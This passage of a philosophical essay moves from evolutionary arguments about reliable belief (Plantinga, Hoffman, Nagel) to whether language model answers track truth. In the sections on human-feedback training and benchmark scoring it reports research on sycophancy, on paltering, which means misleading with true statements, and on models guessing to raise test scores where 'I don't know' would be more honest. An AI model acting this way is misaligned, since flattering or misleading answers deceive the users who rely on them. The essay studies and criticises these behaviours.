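Law addresses this in a later paper, which The Secular Frontier reproduces under the title *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*. He suggests that what a belief means depends partly on the behaviour it leads to. For example, a thirsty man will survive only if he walks five miles south to the nearest water. If he has a brain state that, together with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, that state is much more likely to mean "there's water five miles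 south" than "there's water five miles north" or "Paris is the capital of Bolivia". If it does mean that, his belief is true. A man whose brain state sent him north would probably have a false belief, and he would die of thirst.

Law doesn't claim that behaviour settles meaning completely. He compares the way a belief gets its content to a points system, in which several properties count towards the belief having a given content and none is essential. His suggestion works even if content has no causal effect, because the link between meaning and behaviour is part of what it is to have a belief with that content. So selection could favour true beliefs while acting only on the states that cause behaviour. Law admits that he hasn't proved such links exist, and that Plantinga could still try to show that naturalism makes them unlikely.

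But it is hard to see why a state of Paul's brain would count as a belief about races if it occurred only when tigers appeared and had no connection with racing. Boudry and Vlerick likewise argue in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* that Plantinga's view of how beliefs get their contents is incoherent. Theories like Millikan's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, provide another link by making a state's content depend on what the state was selected to do. If any theory of this kind is right, the content of the worm's belief depends at least partly on the facts that made the structure useful.

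Selection can still favour frequent mistakes. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a tiger, that running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and that staying when there is a tiger does harm equivalent to losing 1,000. Ignoring a rustle then loses the animal an average of 50 units, so an animal that always runs does far better than one that never does. If the animal that always runs believes each time that there is a tiger, 95% of those beliefs are false. Fitelson and Sober distinguish the probability that an animal believes something when it is true from the probability that it is true when the animal believes it. Here the first is 100% and the second is 5%. However, the animal might only believe that there *may* be a tiger, which would be true every time and make it run just as fast.

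### Doubting everything

Plantinga uses an example to show how a low or unknown probability could lead to doubt about everything. You buy a thermometer, then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. You can't tell how likely yours is to work. If it reads 30 °F and you have no other information, you shouldn't believe it is 30 °F outside. He thinks a naturalist should doubt her brain in the same way.

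Fitelson and Sober reject several parts of this:

- People who don't know how probable special relativity is, given that birds fly, needn't give up special relativity. Not knowing a probability is no reason for doubt by itself.
- A naturalist may have other grounds for trusting her faculties. You would believe that you had drawn the seven of diamonds if you saw the card, even though the chance of drawing it was only 1 in 52.
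- Losing confidence that 90% of your beliefs are true doesn't commit you to doubting that 50% are, let alone to doubting each one.

The comparison with special relativity is a little unfair, since birds have nothing to do with physics, whereas the origin of a faculty has a good deal to do with whether it works, as the factory example shows. The third point is more damaging. A person who thinks her judgments about politics are often wrong doesn't usually conclude that she can't tell whether the kettle is on.

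You could get other grounds for trusting the thermometer by testing it in melting ice. Plantinga says that the naturalist can't test her faculties without relying on them. Fitelson and Sober reply that a theist can't either, and one could say the same to Taylor. Plantinga would answer that only the naturalist has been given a specific reason to worry. So the naturalist has to defend herself at step 3, by denying that the probability is low.

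### Hoffman's simulations

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman uses a different argument to reach a conclusion like Plantinga's. He argues that evolution has shaped our perception to show us what is good for us, and that our perception therefore generally hides what is really there. He compares objects in space to icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps you open a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular.

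Part of Hoffman's evidence comes from simulations in "Natural selection and veridical perceptions" (2010), which he wrote with Justin Mark and Brian Marion. Simulated creatures competed for territories holding different amounts of a resource. Some saw the exact amounts, while others saw only a few categories, which took less energy. When accurate perception used enough extra energy, the creatures with simpler perception drove the accurate ones to extinction. The accurate creatures did even worse when a middling amount of the resource was best and their competitors' categories grouped amounts by how much they benefited the creatures.

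"The Interface Theory of Perception" (2015), by Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash, describes a later simulation in which a robot collects drinks cans from squares on a grid. A square has from 0 to 10 cans, worth 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points respectively, so five cans are worth the most and ten are worth nothing. The robot sees each square as one of two colours. Its genes determine which colour it sees for each number of cans and how it moves, and higher-scoring robots leave more descendants. After many generations, the robots' colours group the squares by points rather than by number of cans.

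We can see why by comparing two ways of colouring the squares, if every number of cans is equally common:

| Colouring | Red: average points | Green: average points | Red: average cans | Green: average cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number (red 0–5, green 6–10) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 8 |
| By points (red 0–2 and 8–10, green 3–7) | 1.3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that colours squares by points can head for green and average 8 points, while one that colours them by number gains little from heading for either colour. But this result depends on the robot seeing only two colours. If it could see the exact number just as easily and knew the points for each, it would choose five cans over three and score even higher.

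The set-up also assumes that the robot needs cans for only one purpose. Suppose it sometimes had a second task, where more cans were always better. Colouring by points would be useless for that task, because red and green squares both contain five cans on average. Marlene Berke and colleagues tested this more generally in "Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations" (2022). In their simulations, selection increasingly favoured accurate perception as the same perceptual system had to serve more goals. Humans use sight to find food, throw stones, recognise faces and thread needles, so these simulations seem closer to our situation than a robot with one task.

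In "Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" (2021), Hoffman and his colleagues also present a theorem that a strategy aimed at fitness almost always beats one aimed at truth when there are many possible perceptions. An animal using their truth strategy works out the most likely state of the world and acts as if it were certain, so it eats a mushroom that is 60% likely to be edible and 40% likely to be deadly. An animal using the fitness strategy weighs both possibilities and leaves the mushroom alone. But an animal that accurately perceived the 40% risk of death would leave it alone too, so the truth strategy loses because it ignores uncertainty, not because it perceives the world accurately.

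Some critics add that Hoffman relies on evolution, with its organisms and resources, to argue that we don't perceive things as they are. He replies that he needs only the abstract logic of variation and selection. Even if that reply works, the evolved robots don't support wholesale doubt. When a robot sees green, the square has between three and seven cans, and if someone took the cans away, the robot would see red. Its perception is sensitive to a truth that matters to it, even though that perception doesn't resemble the cans and leaves out their exact number.

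### Arithmetic, physics and metaphysics

We can't infer much from this about beliefs that made no difference to our ancestors. Plantinga jokes that only the occasional assistant professor of logic needs Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. He also mentions a suggestion that Darwin's doubt was about religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday ones. Boudry and Vlerick complain that Plantinga doesn't distinguish common-sense beliefs from scientific ones. *What, however, is the EAAN*, from Evolving Thoughts, similarly separates beliefs about our surroundings, which are likely to be reliable, from social and metaphysical ones.

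Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher and an atheist, applies the doubt to scientific theory and to reasoning, where it is strongest. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that evolution gives us no reason to trust our minds when we theorize about atoms and the cosmos, because these subjects are so far from the conditions in which our minds evolved. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he distinguishes reasoning from seeing. We can treat the way a thing looks as a sign of how it is, and accept an evolutionary explanation of why such signs are usually right. But when we notice that two of our beliefs contradict each other, he argues, we understand that they can't both be true, which is more than feeling an urge to drop one of them, as we might feel an urge to avoid a snake.

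Nagel is right that evolution can't be our reason for trusting logic, since we need logic to follow the theory of evolution. But a naturalist can trust a valid argument because it is valid and still use evolution to explain how people became able to follow it. This explanation must show more than that logical habits were useful, since Popper's interactionist was right that usefulness and validity are different. Fitelson and Sober suggest that the same form of inference may help people reason about both tigers and quantum physics. If so, our ancestors needed only a few general abilities, which their descendants could put to new uses.

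Arithmetic suggests how this might have happened. In a 2004 study, Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no settled words for numbers above five. They could estimate and compare sums of large groups of dots about as well as French speakers could, but they struggled with exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. So people may inherit a rough sense of quantity, while counting words and methods of calculation learned from others let them be sure that 7 + 5 is 12 and not 11 or 13. A long proof likewise breaks a difficult question into steps small enough for many people to check.

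Physics has a further check, because its theories make predictions that can fail. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of it. Knowing where Neptune was gave our ancestors no advantage in survival or reproduction.

Koons, in *Epistemological Objections to Materialism*, doubts that success like this is enough for knowledge. Physicists prefer simple and elegant theories, and he asks why simplicity should be a guide to the true laws. He imagines that God designed the laws to encode certain dietary rules, and that the laws merely happened to be elegant. Physicists who relied on elegance would then be right only by luck. Koons thinks knowledge requires a causal connection between a law's simplicity and its being a law, and that materialism rules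 this out.

A naturalist can answer that people learned what kind of simplicity to prefer from theories that had already worked. Koons accepts that they may have learned it this way, but he still asks why the fundamental laws share that kind of simplicity. That is a fair question, and the naturalist may have no answer except that the laws do. But physicists can learn from failed predictions even if nobody knows why nature is simple. If the laws had been messier, the elegant theories would have kept failing, and physicists could have learned to prefer something else.

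Metaphysics has fewer checks. Philosophers can find contradictions in each other's arguments, but no instrument will show that naturalism is false. A naturalist who accepts everything above should therefore be less sure of naturalism than of the tiger in front of her. The same goes for the belief that God designed our faculties to be reliable, which is no easier to test.

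## A language model answering from its training

When Paul sees a tiger, light from the tiger keeps his belief about it up to date. A language model that answers without a search engine or other tools has no such contact with its subject. If someone asks the model who first walked on the moon and it prints "Neil Armstrong", its only new input is the question. Everything else that goes into the answer is in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

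### How the moon landing reached the weights

Training starts with a vast collection of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. The usual penalty for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual token. The penalty is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

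If 100 passages in the collection begin "The first person to walk on the moon was", and 97 of them go on to name Armstrong, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives his name a probability of 0.97. So training rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use the same example, borrowed from Murray Shanahan, in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* and conclude that language models "cannot discern truth".

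But people wrote "Armstrong" because millions watched him on television, journalists reported what they saw, and later writers relied on the journalists. If Buzz Aldrin had climbed down the ladder first, the newspapers would have reported that, the training program would have set the weights differently, and the model would now print "Buzz Aldrin". The answer meets Nozick's condition as long as we count the training as part of the method. If we count only the computer and its finished weights, the answer fails the condition, because those weights would produce "Neil Armstrong" whoever had gone first.

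Floridi and colleagues point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers, which illustrates how much depends on the writers of the training text. Even that model would get some things right. It could probably say that Saturn was in Pisces throughout 1995, because astrologers copy the positions of the planets from tables that astronomers calculate. But its descriptions of people born that year would have no connection with their actual characters.

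A model answering from its training can't reflect a fact that changes after training ends. If training ends in March and a president resigns in June, the model will keep giving the old name, just as a printed tide table doesn't change when a gale delays the tide. In Reynolds's terms, any correction behind the answer is inherited and not live. Someone who has spent six months in Antarctica without news would make the same mistake, but she would learn of the resignation from the first newspaper she saw. Telling the model about the resignation wouldn't change its weights, although it could affect the model's answers for the rest of that conversation.

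The model responds to the question, and it isn't limited to answers that somebody has already written down. Floridi and colleagues note that models solve more multi-step problems when the user tells them to think "step by step", and attribute this to imitation of how people set out their reasoning. They may be right, but every token the model prints also becomes part of the input for the next one. If it writes down the carry in a long addition, the carry can affect the next digit, much as the voltage on a carry wire does in an adder. If the imitation gives the right digits for sums that nobody has written down, those answers are as truth-sensitive as the adder's.

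### Many writers, or one writer copied many times

Since training draws on many writers, a model can be right more often than any one of them. Suppose five independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837,

or about 84%. With 25 sources it rises to about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet published a result of this kind, about juries, in 1785.

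Whether a model gets this benefit depends partly on how it chooses its words. Suppose it has learned to give each answer a probability equal to the share of sources that support it. If it always prints the most probable answer, its answer matches the majority of sources and is right 84% of the time. But chatbots usually pick words with some randomness to vary their answers. A model that picked answers strictly in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single source.

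Shared errors also remove the gain. If four of the five sources copied the other one, the majority is right only as often as that one source, 70% of the time. Pooling makes things worse when each source is usually wrong. If each of five independent sources is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Popular misconceptions can have this effect. When Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people get wrong, the largest models they tried were generally the least truthful. Those models predate ChatGPT, and companies have since trained their models against many such errors.

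### Three wrong birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Like the faulty typewriter's output, these answers changed while the right answer stayed the same. If one had been right, it would have been only accidentally true, even if the same model's answer about the moon was more than accidentally true. So it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is truth-sensitive without specifying which answers.

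Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect some even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their argument connects producing true statements with telling them from false ones.

Divide the model's possible outputs into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. We can use the model as a judge by saying that it accepts an output if it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. We then test it on a mixture, half of it valid outputs drawn as they occur in the training text and half of it errors picked at random. If it misjudges a share m of the mixture, then

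share of errors in what the model produces ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model produces outputs it accepts and how often such outputs occur in its training text. Training on prediction tends to make δ small.

We can see why this holds by looking at the two ways of misjudging:

- The model may accept an error. It then gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. So if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, they must make up at least a tenth of what it produces.
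- The model may reject something valid. Suppose a tenth of the real text consists of outputs that it rejects. If δ is small, about a tenth of what it produces must also be outputs that it rejects. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

These shares add up to 2m, because m is their average. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If δ is negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of birthday claims should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it generates them.

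A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues recover an earlier result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model trained only on prediction to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to an estimate by Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only one of their species in the net, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet in the net. Similarly, the facts that a text mentions only once give an idea of how much it leaves out.

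This doesn't mean that language models have to make things up. One that always printed "I don't know" would never make an error, though it would be very bad at predicting text. The result covers only training on prediction, and companies then train their models further, often to reduce hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues think many hallucinations survive this further training because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. They recommend changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination, because developers will still care most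 about the main ones.

OpenAI's post introducing the paper shows how accuracy can hide this. It compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini would come first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

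### Answers that people like

Much of the further training uses people's judgments. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of two answers they prefer. A second program learns to predict these preferences, and the training program adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second program predicts people will prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the model therefore learns to satisfy people rather than to be accurate, and that "truth carries no gradient" in this training, meaning that nothing in it pushes the weights towards truth.

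When a model is trained on people's preferences, people mark down the falsehoods they notice. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of training made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But it can also reward mistakes that people don't notice. Suppose a model can either give a definite answer, which is right half the time, or say that it isn't sure. People prefer the definite answer unless they spot a mistake in it, and they spot 40% of mistakes. They will then prefer the definite answer 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the time, so training will favour it. Of the definite answers they prefer, 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% are false.

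People may also prefer answers that agree with their beliefs. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. If two users with opposite opinions about a vaccine each get an answer that agrees with them, the answers depend on the users' opinions rather than on the facts about the vaccine.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback was associated with greater indifference to truth. The training made models more likely to palter, which means misleading someone with true statements. A car seller palters if he mentions the new engine and leaves out the failing brakes. Each of his statements may be truth-sensitive, since he wouldn't have mentioned a new engine if the car had an old one. But the customer is still left with a false belief about the car, so truth-sensitivity in each sentence isn't enough for an honest answer.

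### Looking for truth inside the model

The thermometer with the scrambled scale gave the wrong numbers although its mercury followed the temperature. Similarly, a language model might have an internal state that follows the truth even when its printed answer doesn't.

Researchers use probes to look for such a state. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to sort these lists, usually by whether they came from true or false statements.

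Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that two categories, true and false, are too few, because a model may have learned nothing about the subject. They tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion weights each, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes with two categories often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. However, when asked, one model called far too many statements false.

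Their own probe has three categories and looks at every token, whereas most earlier probes look only at the last one. It sorted the statements better, including those on topics it hadn't been trained on. It also found nearly two separate directions for truth and falsehood among the model's internal numbers (1.93 by their measure). If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one scale, a single direction would be enough to represent both, and the measure would be 1.

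They also tested whether these numbers affect what the model prints. Just before the word that would complete a statement, they shifted the numbers along the direction for truth. This changed the probability of the right word differently from that of a random word of the same length, by about 0.44 standard deviations, so the probe had found something the model uses. The difference was only 0.16 when they used the direction found by one of the simpler probes.

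It is less clear that this something is truth. The training text is nearly always right about where a city is, so a state that followed only the text would look just like one that followed the truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves define the state they are looking for in terms of what the model's information supports.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separate the two by studying mistakes. They asked two open models 12,293 factual questions. One of them, Llama-3-8B, answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name in the question to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's probabilities a lot, the answer had come from something the model had learned about that name. This was true of 1,406 of the wrong answers but not of the other 7,381.

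For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often appear together. (The paper itself seems to make a mistake of this kind. It gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct answer, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see whether a probe ranks the right one higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. With Llama, the probes succeeded 91–93% of the time when the wrong answers had little to do with the name, but only 58–69% of the time when the wrong answers came from associations like the one between Obama and Chicago. In the second case, ranking answers by the probability the model gave them succeeded 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

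Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They acknowledge that part of this difference comes from how they sorted the mistakes, but interfering with other parts of the model gave the same pattern. Hard-to-detect mistakes were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

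This also limits how well a model can learn to say "I don't know". After training on mistakes that had little to do with the name, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, though it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on mistakes from associations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Rewording the question

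A truth-sensitive output should stay the same when the right answer does, and a spelling mistake doesn't make a statement less true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering the words as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translating the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements so that poor results would reflect the models and not just a probe's unfamiliarity with the wording.

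Across the ten models studied, true statements generally became harder to tell from false ones as the wording became less like ordinary text. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements, a probe could at first rank a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time, but that rate fell steadily as the wording got stranger. The rate fell about as quickly for questions the model had answered correctly in their normal form. Adding "not" made almost no difference after accounting for the change in truth value.

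Some of this is unsurprising, since heavy typos also make a sentence harder for people to read. A weaker internal signal doesn't mean the model would have given the wrong answer. The translation results are more troubling, because the French sentences were no harder for the model to predict than the English ones.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, warn against concluding from such failures that a model knows nothing. They accept the general form of the argument. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's may have memorised the answers. But a failure can have other explanations. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as three or so tokens rather than as separate letters. People also fail in systematic ways. After studying a list with words like "bed",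 "tired" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it.

That comparison suits the mistake about Obama and Chicago particularly well, because an association produces both errors. The list experiment shows that confidently remembering a word is weak evidence that the word was on the list, though nobody concludes from it that people have no memory. The same caution applies to a model's confident answers.

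### Answers that don't last

A model that gives the same answer every time may still abandon it easily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that one version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then added misleading material to the prompt, such as a wrong answer that other AI agents supposedly agreed on. Accuracy fell to 33.8%.

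Deferring to other agents when they agree can be reasonable. If five independent sources were each right 70% of the time, their agreement would be good evidence, and a model that ignored it would revise its answers too little. But the model can't tell from the text alone whether the other agents are independent or know anything about the subject.

Xu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep a correct answer under pressure if it also got related facts right. For each question, they wrote roughly eight related ones, for instance about other parts of the same person's career. Among the questions that a model had always answered correctly, they compared the 35% with the best results on related questions to the 35% with the worst. When other agents put pressure on Qwen3, accuracy fell by 17.6% in the first group and by 28.8% in the second.

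Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a more formal measure. (Fitelson is the philosopher who criticised Plantinga's use of probability with Sober.) Suppose a model gives strong support to "Oslo is in Norway" but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then less secure than it looks, if "belief" is the right word. For a statement P that the model believes, according to a probe, they define its stability as

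γ(P) = the share of the other statements x the model doesn't reject for which Pr(P | x) stays above the model's threshold for belief.

They estimated Pr(P | x) by probing the model as it processed "Given x, P". Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities and between 0.7 and 0.75 for those about medicines and words.

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability. They then challenged the model's judgment of each statement three times, as a user who disagreed might. The model's support for the less stable statement moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but the effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. This suggests that stability may help predict which answers will last, but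 it is far from a reliable guide.

Even stability would not be enough for truth-sensitivity. Dies and colleagues point out that a false judgment that resists all evidence against it is perfectly stable. The music box that always prints "7 + 5 = 13" is an extreme example.

All of these experiments on internal states and stability used open models with no more than about 73 billion weights, partly because outsiders usually can't look inside commercial models. Larger and newer models may do better or worse.

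### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit "need not be false", because the misrepresentation is about what the speaker is up to.

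*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by the University of Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, argues that it is misleading to say that ChatGPT lies or hallucinates when it produces falsehoods. They say that ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and that its designers made it to produce text that looks as if it could be true, without any real concern for whether it is. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

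*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. This objection has some force against the charge of hard bullshit, which requires intentions. It is less clear that it works against the charge of soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, since something with no concerns has no concern for truth. But a thermometer has no concerns either, and people don't call its readings bullshit, which suggests that a lack of concern isn't enough.

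Hicks and colleagues could reply that a thermometer's makers designed it to follow the temperature, whereas a language model's makers trained it to imitate text. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the outputs are truth-sensitive. Someone bluffing about the moon landing would give the same answer whoever had gone first. A model's answer of "Neil Armstrong" differs from such a bluff because it depends on what people wrote about the landing, which depends on who went first. The three birthdays are much closer to what Frankfurt had in mind, because they are presented as knowledge but have no connection with the actual date.

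*Machine Bullshit* treats indifference as a matter of degree. Its "Bullshit Index" is high when a model's assertions depend little on the probabilities it assigns to them. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it rated probable would get a low score, even though its statements would mostly be false. This fits Frankfurt's view of liars and the bent adding machine, whose answers were all wrong but still usable.

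*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* argues that the word does harm in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce the risks of these tools and hides what they might be good for. That may be a good reason for teachers to avoid the word, but it doesn't show that the description is false.

### Whether "Armstrong" refers to anyone

So far we have assumed that a model's output has meaning. Some writers deny this. They regard a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021, and think its sentences mean no more than the stones on Taylor's hillside would if they had rolled into place.

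Names are a good test. Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A man who believes only, and falsely, that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, because he got the name from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Einstein.

The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains. A person who learns a name must usually intend to use it as others did. A model has no such intention, but Koch thinks its design replaces that intention, because designers build models to use words the way they are used in the training texts.

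*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone. A researcher might similarly count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without considering what the books mean. The paper therefore looks to the designers' intentions. A bank's computer can send a message to "Samuel" that refers to a particular customer, although nobody at the bank is thinking of him. A thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to. Likewise, the paper argues, a language model's outputs can be true or false because its designers meant it to give true answers to questions.

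The comparison with counting "and" seems weak. A count of "and" would be the same if the books were about different people, but a model's weights record which names go with which achievements. The paper also bases its account of training partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, while admitting that this description repeats published material and doesn't come from introspection. It also concedes to Koch that an exact copy of a language model that came together by accident, without training on human writing, would not be stating truths. So both sides think that a model's words get their meaning partly from the people who wrote the training text.

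Relying on the designers has a further problem. The paper uses Millikan's idea of a proper function, but Millikan bases functions on selection, and training selected weights that predicted text well and produced answers that raters liked. This suggests that a model's function is to predict text and please raters, and only indirectly to tell the truth. The designers may have intended more than this, just as Intel's engineers intended the Pentium to divide correctly.

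On either account, the output's meaning is derived, like that of a calculator's digits. Even if both accounts fail and "Neil Armstrong" refers to nobody when a model prints it, the output is still evidence about who first walked on the moon, because the model would probably have printed different letters if it had been someone else. The white quartz on the hillside could likewise be evidence about the border without meaning anything.

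If we said that a model's output means nothing, we could no longer say that the model makes mistakes. For example, the three dates that DeepSeek-V3 printed are wrong only if they are about Adam Kalai's birthday.

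## A language model whose output is checked

A language model that guesses Adam Kalai's birthday would do better if it could look the date up. Companies now let many models search the web, run programs, or submit their work to a checker, a separate process that accepts or rejects it. The model's weights stay the same, but a fact missing from them can now change what the user sees.

Suppose we connect the faulty typewriter, which strikes its keys at random, to a device that reads each slip and destroys everything except correct sums. We would wait a very long time for a slip, but any that came out would be true, and not by luck, because the device would have destroyed it if the sum were wrong. The typewriter and the device together are therefore sensitive to the truth, even though the typewriter itself is no more sensitive than before.

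### Inherited and live correction

Brett Reynolds gives a general account of such cases in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He uses "arrangement" for a model together with any records, tools, checkers and reviewers used for a given task. An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

Answerability is derivative, or inherited, when it comes from corrections that people made before training. Training on text about the subject isn't enough to provide it. Propagandists also revise what they write, but they do so to persuade an audience or follow a party line, so a model trained on propaganda inherits the wrong corrections. Answerability is live when a new mismatch between the output and the subject can still change the output.

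Corrective control requires more, since the arrangement must be able to detect a new error and repair it. Reynolds lists five features that this takes. Take the model whose training ended before the president resigned, and suppose it can now search the news:

1. **Target access.** The search returns a page that reports the resignation.
2. **Detectability.** The arrangement can register that the page and the model's draft answer name different people.
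3. **Independence.** The page doesn't just repeat the model's mistake, as it might if the same model had written it.
4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to act on. It concerns the president's name, and not just something or other in the answer.
5. **Effective uptake.** The arrangement can put the new name into the answer in time to be useful.

Control requires at least a little of all five features, connected along one path. Each feature can be stronger or weaker beyond that minimum, and Reynolds doesn't combine them into a score. In his example, a separate monitor correctly warns when a thermometer's readings drift, but the staff ignore every warning, so the first four features are present and the fifth is missing.

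A search can also add nothing if the index is out of date, or if the system passes on only half of the relevant page or picks a passage that shares the question's wording but not its subject. Reynolds calls a route like this decorative.

Companies also use checkers during training, rewarding a model when its program passes tests or its proof is valid. All five features may be present while the training runs. Afterwards the model keeps the effects of those corrections but no longer has the checker, so what it gained is inherited. Losing the checker may matter little for sums, whose answers never change, but the earlier corrections won't help the model give today's temperature.

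### Which addition should help with what

Reynolds expects each addition to help mainly with tasks that need what it supplies:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model several times and keeping the commonest answer | Inconsistent reasoning | Facts that none of the answers had access to |
| Training on raters' preferences | Conversation, and facts the raters can check | Facts the raters can't check |
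| Searching records | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a measurement or an experiment |
| Running code or a calculator | Calculations, and programs that the model revises after seeing the results | Wrong choice of tool, old data, tests that don't match the goal |
| Images or sound | Recognising what is there | Exact measurement |
| Results of actions, or expert review | Mistakes that show up quickly and clearly | Mistakes that reviewers rarely see or can't judge |

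He accepts that training on text can be enough when the text contains everything relevant. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal record of the board, which affected the moves it predicted. But the moves in Othello determine the position, whereas a patient's medical notes don't determine her blood pressure this morning.

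Reynolds hasn't yet tested these proposals on real systems. His main experiment would give a model two sets of medical questions, one about what the guidelines recommend and the other about a particular patient's current condition. Search should help mostly with the first set and a measuring tool mostly with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his proposals.

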